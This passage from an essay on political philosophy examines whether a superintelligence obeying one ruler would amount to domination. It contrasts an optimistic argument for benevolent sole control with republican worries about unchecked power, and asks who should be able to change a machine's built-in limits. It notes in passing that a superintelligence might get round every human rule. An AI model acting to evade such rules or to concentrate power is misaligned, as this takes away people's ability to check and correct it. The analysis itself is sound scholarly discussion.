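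This difficulty is smaller for the Regent's subjects, because her power comes from an army and a legal code, which other people could take over. Nobody can take over a machine's intelligence in this way. Still, greater ability does not always bring power over others. A patient who understands nothing about surgery can refuse an operation, as long as the surgeon needs a signature and the hospital enforces the rule. But a more capable party does dominate others if it can get round every such rule, and writers on superintelligence often expect that a superintelligence could.

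The machine might instead obey one person. According to an optimistic argument from online discussions of AI in 2026, past rulers did harm mainly because they feared rivals, competed for wealth and received bad information. Someone in sole control of an obedient superintelligence would be secure, could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and could get an honest answer to any question. Most people in this position would supposedly become better over decades or centuries, though with a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a very bad outcome.

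Nobody has ever held power like this, so there is little evidence either way. If the argument is right, it answers the worry that power corrupts, but not the objection from unchecked power, since a ruler who grows kinder every year can still close any newspaper he likes. The conditions that are supposed to improve him also make his power more complete. The autocrats in Myerson's model need captains, who can desert or depose them. A ruler whose machines do the fighting and the work needs no captains and need not worry if all his subjects disobey him at once.

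The same machine could also limit the ruler. Suppose it is designed so that it cannot carry out an order to close a newspaper unlawfully. This limit is internal to the machine but external to the ruler, who would be as helpless as a king whose soldiers refuse to fire. It would protect the newspaper's editor even if the ruler came to hate her, which his improved character could not do.

The editor's protection would then depend on who can change the design. If the ruler can change it, it binds him no more than a constitution would bind the Regent if she could repeal it by decree. If his engineers can change it without him, the editor is in their power instead. If nobody can change it, everyone has to live with the designers' mistakes, which is the danger Sparrow saw in fixing a machine's motives permanently. Republicans would want any change to require the agreement of courts and an elected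 legislature, and the machine to be unable to act on a change without that agreement.
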